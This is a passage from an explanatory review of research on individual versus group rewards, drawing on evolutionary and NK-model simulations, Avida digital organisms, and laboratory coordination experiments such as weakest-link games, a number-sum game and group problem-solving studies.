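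They used evolution to find the behaviour that each method eventually favours, and they do not suggest that employees adapt like this. Their "rewards" are therefore copies of players rather than pay. This matters for free riding because the simulated payoffs already include any cost to the player, and the group's total includes everybody's payoffs. The program can therefore select groups on costs that an employer usually can't observe.

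### Where each method did better

Group selection produced the better groups in a much larger part of the game space than individual selection did. In another large part, the two methods did equally well. Ladley and colleagues present this comparison as maps of the payoffs, without percentages, but they report that group selection produced the best individual player in nearly half of all games. This surprised them because individual selection is designed to find such players.

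The published version, *The impact of individual versus group rewards on work group performance* (Ladley, Wilkinson and Young, 2015), describes group rewards as producing the best groups and the best individuals in most types of game. "Nearly half" is less than most, but it may still be well above the share for individual selection, because many games ended in a tie.

The better method depended largely on whether a player could gain at the group's expense. Group selection did better in the prisoner's dilemma because defectors outscore the cooperators they exploit. It also did better in many games where the best group needs a mixture of actions. In one of these, two cooperators get 0.5 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator 0.4, so the mixed pair gets 1.2 in total, compared with 1.0 for two cooperators.

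Suppose the eight members of a group play this game and never vary their choices. Adding up all the pairs gives these scores per round:

| Defectors in the group | Each defector's score | Each cooperator's score | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.5 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 25.2 |

The group does best with one or two defectors. A cooperator who becomes the third defector raises their own score from 3.3 to 4.0 but lowers the group's total by 1.4. Defectors still outscore cooperators when half the group defects, so selecting the highest-scoring individuals will let the number of defectors grow well past the best level for the group. Selecting the best groups will keep that number at one or two.

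In the best group, the cooperators score lower than the defector. Each gives up 0.1 when facing the defector, who gains 0.3. Ladley and colleagues call players who help the group to their own disadvantage "self-sacrificers". A manager who looked only at individual scores could mistake them for free riders, although the group would do worse without them.

### When individual selection did better

Individual selection won in some games where everyone does best by choosing the same action but the population can settle on the wrong one. In one example, two cooperators get 0.5 each and two defectors get 0.6 each. If the players choose differently, the defector gets 0.3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The group does best in this game when everyone defects, so the label "cooperator" doesn't identify the action that is better for the group.

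Ladley and colleagues explain that a player who leaves the inferior outcome loses something but makes the others lose more, and so gains relative to them. This holds for a pair, but not for the first player to switch from cooperating to defecting in a group of eight whose members never vary their choices. That player would score 2.1, while the other seven would score 3.0 each. The advantage appears only after a few players have switched. When two of the other seven members defect, a player gains by becoming the third defector, but another switch raises the group's total only when at least four of the other seven already defect.

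Individual scores favour the better action sooner than the group total does. For a while, players who switch to it raise their own scores but lower the group's, and this conflict of interest helps the population reach an outcome that is better for everyone. Under group selection, the program eliminates a group that begins to change, because its total is lower than its rivals' totals.

The stag hunt gives the opposite result. With the payoffs used earlier, a member of a group of eight gains by switching to stag only if at least six of the other seven already hunt stag, but the switch benefits the group if three do. Whether group rewards help a group escape a coordination failure therefore depends on who loses when players' actions don't match. In the stag hunt, the player who tries the better action loses, whereas in the game where individual selection won, most of the loss falls on those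 who have not yet switched.

In another game, individual selection produced the best individuals, but group selection produced the best groups. Two cooperators get 0.5 each, two defectors get 0.1 each, and players who choose differently get 1.0 each. A lone defector among seven cooperators scores 7.0, but the group's total is only 35. With three defectors, the total is 40.6 and nobody scores more than 5.2. Individual selection led to higher individual scores because it keeps reshuffling the players, which occasionally creates a lone defector.

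### How the evolved players behave

Ladley and colleagues also looked at the strategies that evolved in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.5 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 0.7 for defecting alone and 0.1 for cooperating alone. After a partner had cooperated three times in a row, 98.9% of players evolved under group selection would cooperate, compared with 77.6% of those evolved under individual selection. After three defections, the figures were 55.5% and 30.8%. After two defections followed by cooperation, they were 58.0% and 26.4%.

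The group-selected players were more forgiving, but when a partner defected after a mixed history, players from both methods were about equally likely to retaliate. No single strategy took over, partly because different strategies can lead to the same behaviour. In a group where everyone cooperates, for example, a player who would retaliate against defection acts the same as one who never would, so selection favours neither.

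### Mixed rewards and stable groups

The two methods differ in what the program scores and in whether it keeps successful groups together. To separate these effects, Ladley and colleagues gave each player a mixed score:

score = (1 − α) × own total + α × average total in the group

A player's score depends only on their own total when α = 0 and only on the group's average when α = 1. After each generation, the program removed players who scored below the median. Each survivor stayed in the same group with probability β and otherwise moved to a random one. The researchers tried every combination of α and β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

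Averaged over all the games, the best groups evolved when α and β were both 1, that is, with pure group scores and stable groups. The best individuals also evolved when only the group's score counted. Stability helped, but less than the choice of score. Mixed scores were not better on average, though the average hides differences between games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, groups did best when α was high, and it made no difference whether they stayed together. Cooperators do well with any other cooperators, so shuffling them costs nothing. The highest individual scores came from an intermediate α in stable groups, where an occasional defector could gain without greatly lowering the group's average.
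- In the game that rewards players for choosing differently, the best groups depended mainly on stability. Shuffling breaks up a good balance of cooperators and defectors, much as it separated the drivers from the navigators in the rally crews.
- In the game where the population could settle on the inferior action, a small individual component was enough to get it out. Stability had very little effect.

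These results support mixing individual and group rewards because a small individual component lets a few players try something that at first makes the group's result worse. The reason was different in the pay models, where a mixture could bring effort closer to the efficient level when members harmed one another.

### What a count of games can show

These averages count every game on the grid equally, but nobody knows how often each one occurs at work. Only 121 of the 14,641 games (less than 1%) are modular, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on that player's own action. The payoffs have no interaction effect in 891 games (about 6%), and only 330 games have the payoff ordering of a prisoner's dilemma. Because almost all the games are interdependent, the averages offer little guidance to a firm whose employees mostly work separately.

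In *End of year individual bonuses found to be counter productive* (2015), a University of Sydney summary for the public, the researchers recommend basing end-of-year bonuses on group performance. The simulation does not support such a broad conclusion. It does not model employees who respond to a bonus, differ in ability or find it easier to let others do the work, and the researchers chose the range of games it covers.

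Although the researchers chose the payoffs, the simulations can still disprove the rule that keeping the best individuals always produces the best individuals, because in many games it did not. Since the researchers know every payoff, they can also trace each result to the feature that caused it. They could not test thousands of games with people in a laboratory, but they could test a few from the regions where the simulation predicts opposite results.

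### The NK model

Unlike two-player games, the NK model gives each person several connected decisions to make, as is common at work. Edward Weinberger and Stuart Kauffman applied the model to the immune system in 1989, and Daniel Levinthal applied it to organizations in 1997.

N is the number of yes-or-no decisions in a task, and K is the number of other decisions that affect the value of each one. A product team might have to decide whether to use a metal case, whether to include a large battery, and so on. The researcher builds a task in four steps:

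1. Write the decisions as a string of zeros and ones. With N = 12, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible strings.
2. For each decision, choose the K others that affect its value.
3. For each decision, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of that decision and the K others. With K = 3, each decision has 2⁴ = 16 such numbers.
4. For any string, look up the number that applies to each decision. The average of these N numbers is the performance of the whole solution.

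Researchers picture the strings as points on a landscape, with performance as height. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one decision, and a local peak is a string that performs better than all its neighbours. Someone who changes one decision at a time, and only when it improves performance, will stop at the first peak they reach.

If K is 0, the task is modular, so there is only one peak, and one-step improvements always reach it.

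If K is N − 1, every decision affects every other. Changing one decision replaces all N numbers with new random ones, so a string's height is independent of its neighbours' heights. Each string therefore has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being higher than all N of its neighbours, which would make it a local peak. The expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1), or about 315 when N is 12. Values of K in between usually give intermediate numbers of peaks, because a change then replaces only some of the numbers.

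*The effects of group adaptation on task performance* (Blanco-Fernández, Leitner and Rausch, 2023) describes a holding company's investment programme as a task of low complexity, because the departments can choose investments with little regard to one another. Designing and building a car engine is moderately complex, because the decisions about its parts depend more on each other.

### Two agents on a small landscape

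The smallest interesting case has two agents with one decision each, and each decision affects the value of both. Suppose the random draws are these:

| Decisions of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1's part | Agent 2's part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The agents start at 0 and 0, and each tries to improve only its own part. If either agent switches alone, its part falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Both therefore stay at 0, with an average of 0.60, although switching together would raise the average to 0.85. Rewarding both agents for the average would not help, because either switch alone lowers the average too.

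If one number in the table changes, so that agent 1's part is 0.95 instead of 0.50 when agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, the average for those choices becomes 0.625. Agents who care only about their own parts are still stuck at the start, because agent 2's part would drop to 0.30 if it switched. If both care about the average, agent 2 switches and raises it from 0.60 to 0.625. Agent 1 then switches and raises it to 0.85.

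With the new number, individual rewards would even lead the agents away from the best solution. When both agents are at 1, agent 1 can gain 0.05 by switching back to 0, but agent 2 then loses 0.5. Agent 2 then does better by switching back too, and the pair returns to 0.60. Group rewards remove the traps that come from spillovers, as in the second version, but they can't remove a local peak in the group's performance, as in the first.

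### Pay and the division of decisions

Researchers at the University of Klagenfurt have used larger versions of this model to study pay. In *Interactions between the individual and the group level in organizations*, Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch (2022) gave a group of three agents 12 decisions, four each. In the decomposed version, K was 3 and each decision depended only on the same agent's other three. In the interdependent version, K was 5 and some decisions depended on those of other agents. The decomposed task is still complicated for each agent but modular at the level of the group.

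Each agent starts out knowing one of the 16 possible solutions to their own part. In every period, an agent may learn a solution that differs in one decision from one they already know, and may forget one that isn't currently the best. The agents can't talk to each other. Each picks the known solution with the highest expected pay, assuming the other two will repeat what they did in the previous period. Pay is a weighted average of the agent's own performance and the mean performance of the other two.

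The researchers also varied how long the group stayed together. There were ten experts for each part of the task, and the group formed through an auction in which each place went to the highest bidder, who was the expert expecting the most pay from it. Some groups never changed after that, and others held new auctions every ten periods or every period.

The table shows performance after 200 periods, averaged over 1,500 runs, when agents had a 25% chance of learning a solution in each period. Each figure is a percentage of the best possible performance.

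| Task and group | 75% weight on own part | 50% weight | 25% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed, permanent group | 99.94 | 99.94 | 99.92 |
| Interdependent, permanent group | 91.82 | 93.63 | 94.25 |
| Interdependent, new auction every 10 periods | 92.33 | 94.11 | 94.35 |
| Interdependent, new auction every period | 89.34 | 89.33 | 87.00 |

In the decomposed task, the weights made practically no difference because an agent can't affect the other two parts. The solution that is best for its own part therefore also brings it the highest reward at any of these weights. The tiny differences in the first row come from random variation in the runs.

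In the interdependent task, moving from the most individualistic to the most collective scheme raised the performance of permanent groups by 2.4 percentage points. The theory predicts an improvement, but learning had a much larger effect. With equal weights, agents who never learned reached 75.29%, about 18 points less than those who did.

None of the three schemes aligned pay exactly with the group's performance. That performance is the average of three equal parts, so pay would match it if an agent's own part had a weight of one third. The 25% scheme comes closest to this, and the 75% scheme is furthest from it.

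Collective pay lost its advantage when groups held an auction every period. The most collective scheme then did worst, by 2.3 points, and with a 50% chance of learning it fell 3.4 points behind the most individualistic one. Blanco-Fernandez and colleagues do not explain this reversal. A likely reason is that agents base their choices on what the others did last time, while everyone's part may be changing at once. The more an agent's pay depends on the others' parts, the more its choices depend on outdated information. The two routers that switched links at the same moment had a similar problem.

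The researchers reported significance tests for the effects of learning and of re-forming the group, but not for the differences between pay schemes. These differences still suggest that a measure close to the group's result can work badly when members can't tell what the others are about to do.

### Letting agents exchange decisions

Leitner (2023) extended the model in *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation* by letting agents change who controls which decisions. Five agents shared 15 decisions, starting with three each and holding at most five. At regular intervals, each agent with more than one decision offered one to the others, and the highest bidder received it if the bid was high enough. The weight on an agent's own performance ranged from 5% to 100%, and there were eight patterns of connections between decisions.

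The weight had little effect on performance in decomposable or nearly decomposable tasks. In tasks with many connections between agents, performance was higher when pay was balanced or depended mostly on others' results than when it was strongly individualistic. Leitner shows these effects as curves fitted to the simulated data. With five equal parts, the exactly aligned weight at the start is 20%, at the end of the range that Leitner calls altruistic.

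How much the type of reward mattered also depended on the way agents exchanged decisions. Some agents offered the decision that currently contributed least and bid for those that seemed to contribute most. This short-sighted rule gave the best results when rewards were altruistic and the worst when they were individualistic. Other agents learned which decisions affected each other and tried to collect connected ones, and their performance depended less on the type of reward.

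Organizational researchers often advise firms to give connected tasks to the same person or unit, an idea known as the mirroring hypothesis. Leitner measured how far the agents did this by calculating the share of a decision's connections that stayed within one agent's area. The share was higher for agents who looked for connections than for those who looked only at performance, but in most cases both had lower shares than the original fixed division. Agents saw results only within their own areas, so they sometimes mistook the effect of another agent's change for a connection between two of their own decisions.

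Under very individualistic pay, the fixed division did best in almost all cases. Under altruistic pay, keeping connected decisions together mattered much less. A firm that can't separate its tasks may therefore need pay that reflects the group's result, while the pay scheme matters less for a firm that can. This conclusion assumes that agents coordinate only through pay. If they could talk, they might warn each other of harmful changes under any scheme.

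*The effects of group adaptation on task performance* points out that simulations let researchers control many conditions and follow groups over long periods, but involve no real decision-makers. The NK model also draws payoffs at random, which keeps the average result from depending on one lucky set, but real tasks do not arise by random draw. An engineer often knows why two parts affect each other and can predict the result of changing both, whereas the Klagenfurt agents have to find good combinations by trial.

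### Division of labour among digital organisms

In the games and the NK simulations, researchers fix the possible actions in advance. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) uses a more open system called Avida, in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The paper examines whether groups of these programs evolve to divide roles among their members when some roles bring greater individual rewards.

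An Avida world had 400 groups of up to 25 organisms. An organism could earn a reward for one of five logical operations. Either of the two simplest doubled its running speed, either of the next two tripled it, and the hardest quadrupled it. Faster organisms usually copy themselves sooner, and each copy replaces another member of the group. Selection within groups therefore favoured organisms that performed the best-rewarded operation.

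Selection between groups favoured variety. At regular intervals, the researchers drew five groups at random and copied the one whose members performed the most different operations, and they repeated this 400 times in each round. They ran 30 populations under each combination of pressures and counted the different operations, out of five, that the groups performed at the end:

| Selection pressure | Average number of different operations |
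|---|---|
| Neither | 0.89 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

A group in which everyone chooses the best-rewarded role can score only 1, so the scoring rule nearly guarantees the low result for selection within groups. Adding this pressure to selection between groups did no detectable damage, which was less predictable. However, the two pressures were only partly opposed, because any useful operation also made an organism faster than one that did nothing. When Goldsby and colleagues made every operation slow the organism down, by different amounts, the average under both pressures fell to 3.66, though most roles still survived.

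Movement between groups did more harm than less frequent group contests. When 5% of offspring were born into a different group from their parent's, the average fell from 4.51 to 2.99, and with 20% to 2.05. Holding the contests every 500 time units instead of every 100 lowered it only to 3.85. This fits the results for stable groups in Ladley and colleagues' simulations, in a task where members need to do different things.

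A new group did not always need a copy of every member of the old one. New groups founded by a random sample of five organisms averaged 4.43, about the same as with larger samples, and groups with a single founder still averaged 3.02. This worked because organisms with nearly identical programs could take different roles, as the cells of one body do. The rally crews needed both a driver and a navigator to train successors, but a founder that can produce both kinds of offspring can rebuild the whole crew.

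To find out how the organisms divided the roles, Goldsby and colleagues disabled one ability at a time. Blocking messages between organisms barely lowered the average, from 4.50 to 4.47. Hiding each organism's position in the group lowered it to 4.00. Blocking a number that parents could pass to their offspring separately from the program lowered it the most, to 3.20. The organisms had evolved to use this number to decide which role to take.

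Every group began with identical organisms, but in some groups mutations produced several genetically distinct lineages, each with its own set of roles. These groups faced the original conflict again, because a lineage with better-rewarded roles could crowd out the rest. The lineages nevertheless reproduced at similar rates, because organisms that ran faster also used more processing time on each copy. When Goldsby and colleagues let such groups evolve without contests between groups, more than 85% of the organisms shifted towards faster copying for their reward level, losing the slower copying that had kept the other lineages alive.

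## Laboratory experiments on how groups coordinate

Simulated agents can take hundreds of periods or generations to find actions that fit together. People in a laboratory usually have about an hour, but they can reason about what others will do. In most of the experiments below, no member can gain at another's expense, so groups fail because of poor coordination rather than greed.

### Numbers that must add up to a hidden target

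In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) introduced a game with no individual scores. A computer picks a hidden target between 51 and 100. Each member submits a number between 0 and 50 without talking to the others, and the computer compares the sum with the target. Every member then sees the same feedback, which in some games gives only a direction, such as "Too high", and in others also gives the amount, such as "Too low by 17". The members revise their numbers until the sum equals the target or 15 rounds have passed.

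The task isn't modular, even though the members' numbers are added together, because the group needs an exact total. Whether a member helps by raising their number by 5 depends on what everyone else does at the same moment.

Suppose the target is 70 and ten members each submit 5. The sum is 50, and the computer reports that it is 20 too low. One member could reach the target by adding 20 if nobody else changed their number. If all ten add 20, the sum rises to 250. Even if each adds only 4, the sum becomes 90, which is 20 too high.

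More generally, if each of n members corrects a share s of the gap, then

new gap = (1 − n × s) × old gap

If each of n members corrects a share s of the gap between the group's sum and the target, the gap shrinks only if s is below 2/n. In a pair, each member can correct almost the whole gap and the sum still gets closer to the target. In a group of 17, the sum moves further away if each member corrects more than about 12% of the gap.

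Members who know the amount could each correct an equal share, but the amount rarely divides evenly. If 17 members are 20 short, each can add 1, but then three of them have to add one more, and nobody knows which three. If each member adds the extra 1 with a probability of 3/17, exactly three will do so only about a quarter of the time.

Roberts and Goldstone tested 106 students at Indiana University in 18 groups. Nine groups had two or three members, five had four to seven, and four had 10 to 17. Each group played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback. The students received course credit and no money, but they could leave sooner if they solved the games quickly. The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution:

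| Group size | Direction and amount | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 members | 4.31 | 6.78 |
| 4–7 members | 8.72 | 9.78 |
| 10–17 members | 11.05 | 11.95 |

One person choosing the whole sum would need about 4.6 rounds on average if told only the direction of the error, by halving the remaining range each time. If also told the amount, that person would need at most two. The groups' extra rounds were therefore due to the need to coordinate. Knowing the amount let small groups finish about two and a half rounds sooner but large groups less than one round sooner, probably because members still didn't know how much of the correction to leave to others.

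Students in groups of every size tended to correct slightly too little, though the shortfall was statistically clear only in small groups. But the sums of large groups swung more widely, and some of their members responded to a large reported gap with extreme corrections. Groups of all sizes improved with practice.

Roberts and Goldstone simulated the direction-only games with groups of the same sizes to find out what rule people might be following. Groups of agents that chose a new random correction every round needed 13.63 rounds on average. Groups of agents that kept the same correction until the feedback changed direction, and only then tended to reduce it, needed 10.29. The student groups needed 10.51, and the students also made smaller corrections mainly after the feedback changed direction.

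Large groups also developed something like a division of labour. In small groups, most members kept adjusting their numbers, and their reactions became more alike over the ten games. In large groups, fewer members changed their numbers in any one round, and each member's reactions became more consistent as a game went on. Some kept reacting while others barely changed their numbers. Large groups solved the games faster when their members differed more in how much they reacted.

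Many students in the large groups said afterwards that they had stopped reacting near the target because they assumed someone else would make the last correction. If everyone stopped, the group could deadlock. The group could also fail if members tried to outguess each other. In every large group, at least one person deliberately moved the wrong way to cancel out an expected overreaction, and the groups would have finished sooner without this.

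The study had only four large groups, and members chose their own roles, so the correlation between different roles and faster solutions doesn't prove that the roles caused the speed. The arithmetic of overshooting does make that plausible, and an experimenter could test it by telling some members to hold still.

A manager who judged members by how much they reacted would mistake the steady ones for free riders, much like the self-sacrificers in Ladley and colleagues' simulations. Roberts and Goldstone warn that letting members punish inactive colleagues could hurt the whole group. They also suspect that strong individual rewards would interfere with such roles, but did not include them in their experiment.

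### Weakest-link games

In a weakest-link game, unlike in the number game, one member's high contribution can't make up for another's low one, because the group's result depends on the lowest effort. The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Crawford (1991) describes it in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

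Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating. After each round, they learned the lowest effort in the group. Their pay for the round was

pay = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

The table gives some of the resulting payments:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
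|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most when all choose 7. No member can then gain by slacking, because dropping to 6 would lower that member's pay from $1.30 to $1.20. The game is therefore not a social dilemma, but any effort from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium if all members choose it.

The students' efforts varied widely at first, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort, which was the most common choice in every group that round.

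A simplified case in which members choose only between efforts of 7 and 1 shows why. An effort of 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else also chooses 7 and $0.10 otherwise, while an effort of 1 always pays $0.70. The higher effort is therefore better on average only if the chance that all the others choose it exceeds one half. With one partner, a probability just above one half is enough, but with 15 others who choose independently, each must choose 7 with a probability above 95%.

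To check whether the students had misunderstood the game, Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, so that a high effort could never reduce a member's pay. In the first round, 84% chose 7, the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the researchers restored the cost, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84% chose the lowest level. The students understood what they would earn, but a few rounds in which nearly everyone chose the highest effort had not given them enough confidence in one another to keep choosing it.

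Some of the same students then played in pairs. When pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had just seen large groups fail. When the researchers changed the pairs every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend, so small size alone was not enough to produce high effort. A member of a lasting pair can choose 7 for a few rounds at a loss to encourage the partner, but this makes less sense when the partner will change in the next round.

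Crawford compares these results with a model in which more successful choices spread through a population. When everyone plays in one large group and one player switches to low effort, high effort becomes a losing choice for everyone else. If the players meet in random pairs, a rare low-effort player harms only one partner at a time, so high effort can survive. He suggests only that people who learn from experience face similar pressures, not that the students evolved.

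In another set of experiments by the same team, large groups did not collapse to the lowest effort. Pay rose with the group's median effort and fell with the distance between a member's effort and that median. One cautious member can't pull down the median of nine people. The groups did not reach the best outcome either, and nearly all settled on their first-round median. The minimum and median games both had large groups and many equilibria, so the groups in the first set collapsed because a single member could set the result for everyone.

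Later experimenters found a more lasting remedy than making effort free, which was to enlarge groups gradually. The economist Roberto Weber started with small groups that had learned to choose high efforts and then added members. Roberts and Goldstone report that groups of up to 12 could keep performing well this way. Gradual growth probably helps because only the newcomer's choice is in doubt. In a new group of seven, a member deciding between 7 and 1 under the pay rule above should choose 7 only if they think each of the six others is at least about 89% likely to do so. If five of the six have already proved reliable, the member needs to think only that the newcomer is a little over 50% likely to choose 7.

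Frey (2012) reports in *Learning transfer in small group coordination* that Weber and Colin Camerer found that combining two successful medium-sized groups could cause coordination failure in the merged group. So although success in small groups is useful preparation for larger ones, how the group expands also matters.

### Practice in pairs and coordination in fours

Frey tested whether learning to work in subgroups helps people coordinate as a whole group. He had 52 psychology students play a stag hunt in 13 groups of four. In each round, a player could hunt hare for a guaranteed 2 points or choose one of two stags. Players who chose a stag each earned 16 points if exactly the required number had chosen that stag, and nothing otherwise.

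The groups played 20 training rounds followed by ten test rounds. In the test, a stag always required all four players. The training rounds differed between groups:

- Some groups trained with stags that required all four players, as in the test.
- Others trained with stags that required exactly three. Only three players could earn the high payoff in any round, which gave members a reason to compete over who would be left out.
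- The rest trained with stags that required exactly two. All four players could earn 16 points by splitting into two pairs, one for each stag.

The groups trained in pairs never coordinated on a stag in the test, although pairs had served as building blocks for a larger group in Weber's experiments. Groups trained in threes did so in 4.25 of the ten test rounds on average, and groups trained in fours in about three. Frey compares the players trained in pairs to a tennis player whose habits get in the way in badminton. They had learned to spread out between the stags, but the test required them to converge on one.

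Most players were willing to hunt a stag but didn't choose the same one, so caution was not the main obstacle. Players chose hare in only 9% of all rounds. Hunting a stag in the test was worth the risk if the chance of a full party exceeded one in eight.

The experiment is too small to settle whether practice in subgroups does harm. Groups trained in fours usually succeeded in all ten test rounds or none, so their average could depend on a single group. Frey found a significant difference between training in pairs and training in threes, but did not report one between training in pairs and training in fours. Some of his tests use more observations than there were groups, so he must have counted some groups more than once. This can make a difference look more certain than it is.

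The students had not really mastered forming pairs either. By Frey's count, they split into two successful pairs in an average of only 2.5 of the 20 training rounds. Four players who chose between the stags by tossing coins would do so in 7.5 rounds on average. All players had identical icons on the screen, which made it hard to keep track of a partner. The groups may have done badly in the test because they had not solved the problem they practised, rather than because their subgroups had become too fixed.

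Frey describes an earlier experiment in which he and Robert Goldstone let players choose between stags that needed different numbers of hunters, with larger payoffs for larger parties. Successful parties were mostly pairs and trios, even though bigger ones would have earned much more. This fits the weakest-link results, since each additional hunter a party needs is another person who might not come.

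### Three people or one person on the same problem

So far, the question has been whether a group reaches its own best result. Psychologists have more often asked whether a group does better than individuals, and their results have been mixed. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) suspected that task difficulty was one reason, so they varied it while keeping everything else the same.

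Almaatouq and colleagues had participants assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student values each room at a given number of points, and the aim is to maximize the total while following rules such as "students C and F can't live in the same room". An easy version has six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Almaatouq and colleagues ranked the problems by how long a computer program took to find the best answer.

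Under the rules, the value of one decision can depend on the others. Moving one student to a favourite room may add points but prevent another student from getting a better room next door. When several people work on the problem, they can move different students at once, so one person's move can change which moves are good for the others to make.

In the first phase, 1,200 people solved five problems alone, which gave the researchers a record of each person's skill and speed. In the second phase, 828 of them returned to solve five more problems, each at a different level of complexity. The problems came in random order, with a limit of ten minutes each. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups of three that could communicate by text. The final data covered 234 individuals and 196 groups.

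A group of three might beat one person just because it is more likely to include somebody good. The researchers therefore drew nominal groups, which are sets of three people who had worked alone, and took the result of one member. They chose either a random member or the one who had scored highest, worked fastest or been most efficient in the first phase. The comparison mirrors a manager's choice between giving a job to a team and giving it to one person selected on past performance.

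The results depended on the measure:

- **Solution quality:** Groups scored higher than a random member but slightly lower than the member with the best earlier scores, when all levels of complexity were combined.
- **Speed:** On more complex problems, groups finished sooner than random or high-scoring individuals. On the hardest, they were about as fast as the fastest individuals, but they had no such advantage on simple problems.
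- **Efficiency:** This was the score divided by the time taken. Groups were much less efficient than the chosen individuals on simple problems, but on the hardest they were more efficient than any of them.

Almaatouq and colleagues used a computer record of every move to see where groups gained and lost time. Groups produced a first solution sooner than individuals at every level of complexity. On the hardest problems, they also reached their best solution sooner, perhaps because members divided the work. But after finding their best solution, groups spent longer than individuals trying alternatives and deciding to submit. The time lost was about the same for every problem, while the time gained grew with complexity, so groups gained more time than they lost only on harder problems.

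Groups tried more solutions than individuals and searched more widely, yet their best solutions were no better than those of the high-scoring individuals. In about 14% of cases, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for those individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest letting groups save their best solution or appoint a leader who can decide when to stop. These analyses of how groups worked were exploratory, while the main comparisons were planned in advance.

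Efficiency here means points per minute of elapsed time, not per minute of labour. A manager who gives a problem to one person can give two other problems to the remaining two. A group of three would therefore have to be about three times as efficient as one person to be worth more than three people working on separate problems, and Almaatouq and colleagues did not test for this. Their result is most useful when there is one urgent problem and the others have nothing else to do.

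Complexity may also have a different effect in other tasks. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compared pairs and individuals classifying wildlife photographs for a citizen-science project. Average accuracy fell by nearly 50% from the simplest task to the most complex, and the paper concludes that the burden of coordinating can outweigh the benefit of collaborating on complex tasks. A complex photograph may require expert knowledge that neither partner has, while a large room problem gives three people more moves to divide among them.

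### Twenty tasks instead of one

Researchers can't tell from a study of one task whether such differences come from the task, the participants or the method. After mapping the tasks, Hu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 20 of them. They made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each and had people work alone, in threes or in sixes, which gave 180 conditions. Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone and the rest worked in 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six.

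Hu and colleagues again compared interacting groups with nominal groups of people who had worked alone. Interacting groups did better than a random member of a nominal group in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the conditions with groups. They did better than the best member in only five tasks and 26% of conditions. Depending on the condition, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

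The effect of complexity differed between the two games. In the room problem, the advantage of small groups over an average individual grew with complexity, as Almaatouq and colleagues had found. In Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they pop up, that advantage shrank as complexity increased. Studying only one of these games could have led to the wrong general conclusion about complexity.

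To find out which features of a task mattered, Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 15 tasks and used it to predict the results for the other five. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The most informative feature was whether a task has an answer that people can show to be correct, which accounted for about 20% of the prediction error when groups were compared with the best individual. The next was how much creative thinking the task requires, at just over 10%, and both features favoured groups.

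Divisibility, or whether it is useful for members to work on separate parts, ranked third in that comparison, at close to 5%, and also favoured groups. In the comparison with a random individual, uncertainty about whether a solution would work ranked third and counted against groups.

Interdependence was not among the features, so the experiment could not measure its importance.

The combination of task features often mattered more than any single feature. Groups beat the best individual at making words from letters but not at writing advertisements, although both tasks require creativity. Members can look for words in parallel and pool what they find because anyone can check whether a string of letters is a word, but they have to discuss advertisements because they can't easily tell which one will attract more readers.

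MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that the task explains about 40–43% of the variation. It also reports that individuals tended to do better on creative or open-ended work. That is true of open-ended tasks such as advertisement writing, but in *The Task Space* itself, creativity as a separate feature predicted better results for groups.

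The predictions are a stronger test than fitting a model to known results, but they cover only five new tasks. Hu and colleagues resampled the data from those five, which does not show how the model would perform on a different five. They also assigned people to whole tasks rather than varying one feature at a time, so an effect attributed to a feature may come from something else that tends to accompany it.

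### Why a group advantage does not settle how to reward people

A group's advantage over an individual does not show whether individual rewards would serve the group. Suppose four clerks enter forms from separate piles, the best at 120 an hour and the others at 100 each. Together they enter 420 an hour, far more than the best clerk alone, but the task is modular and individual pay would work well.

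Two clerks sharing a tray enter 190 forms an hour when one picks out the easy ones. Pay by individual count has lowered their total by 10, but they still enter more than the 120 the better clerk would alone. A roped party of climbers moves more slowly than its best climber would alone, yet rewarding each climber's speed can't slow the party down. A group can therefore do better or worse than its best member whether or not individual rewards help it.

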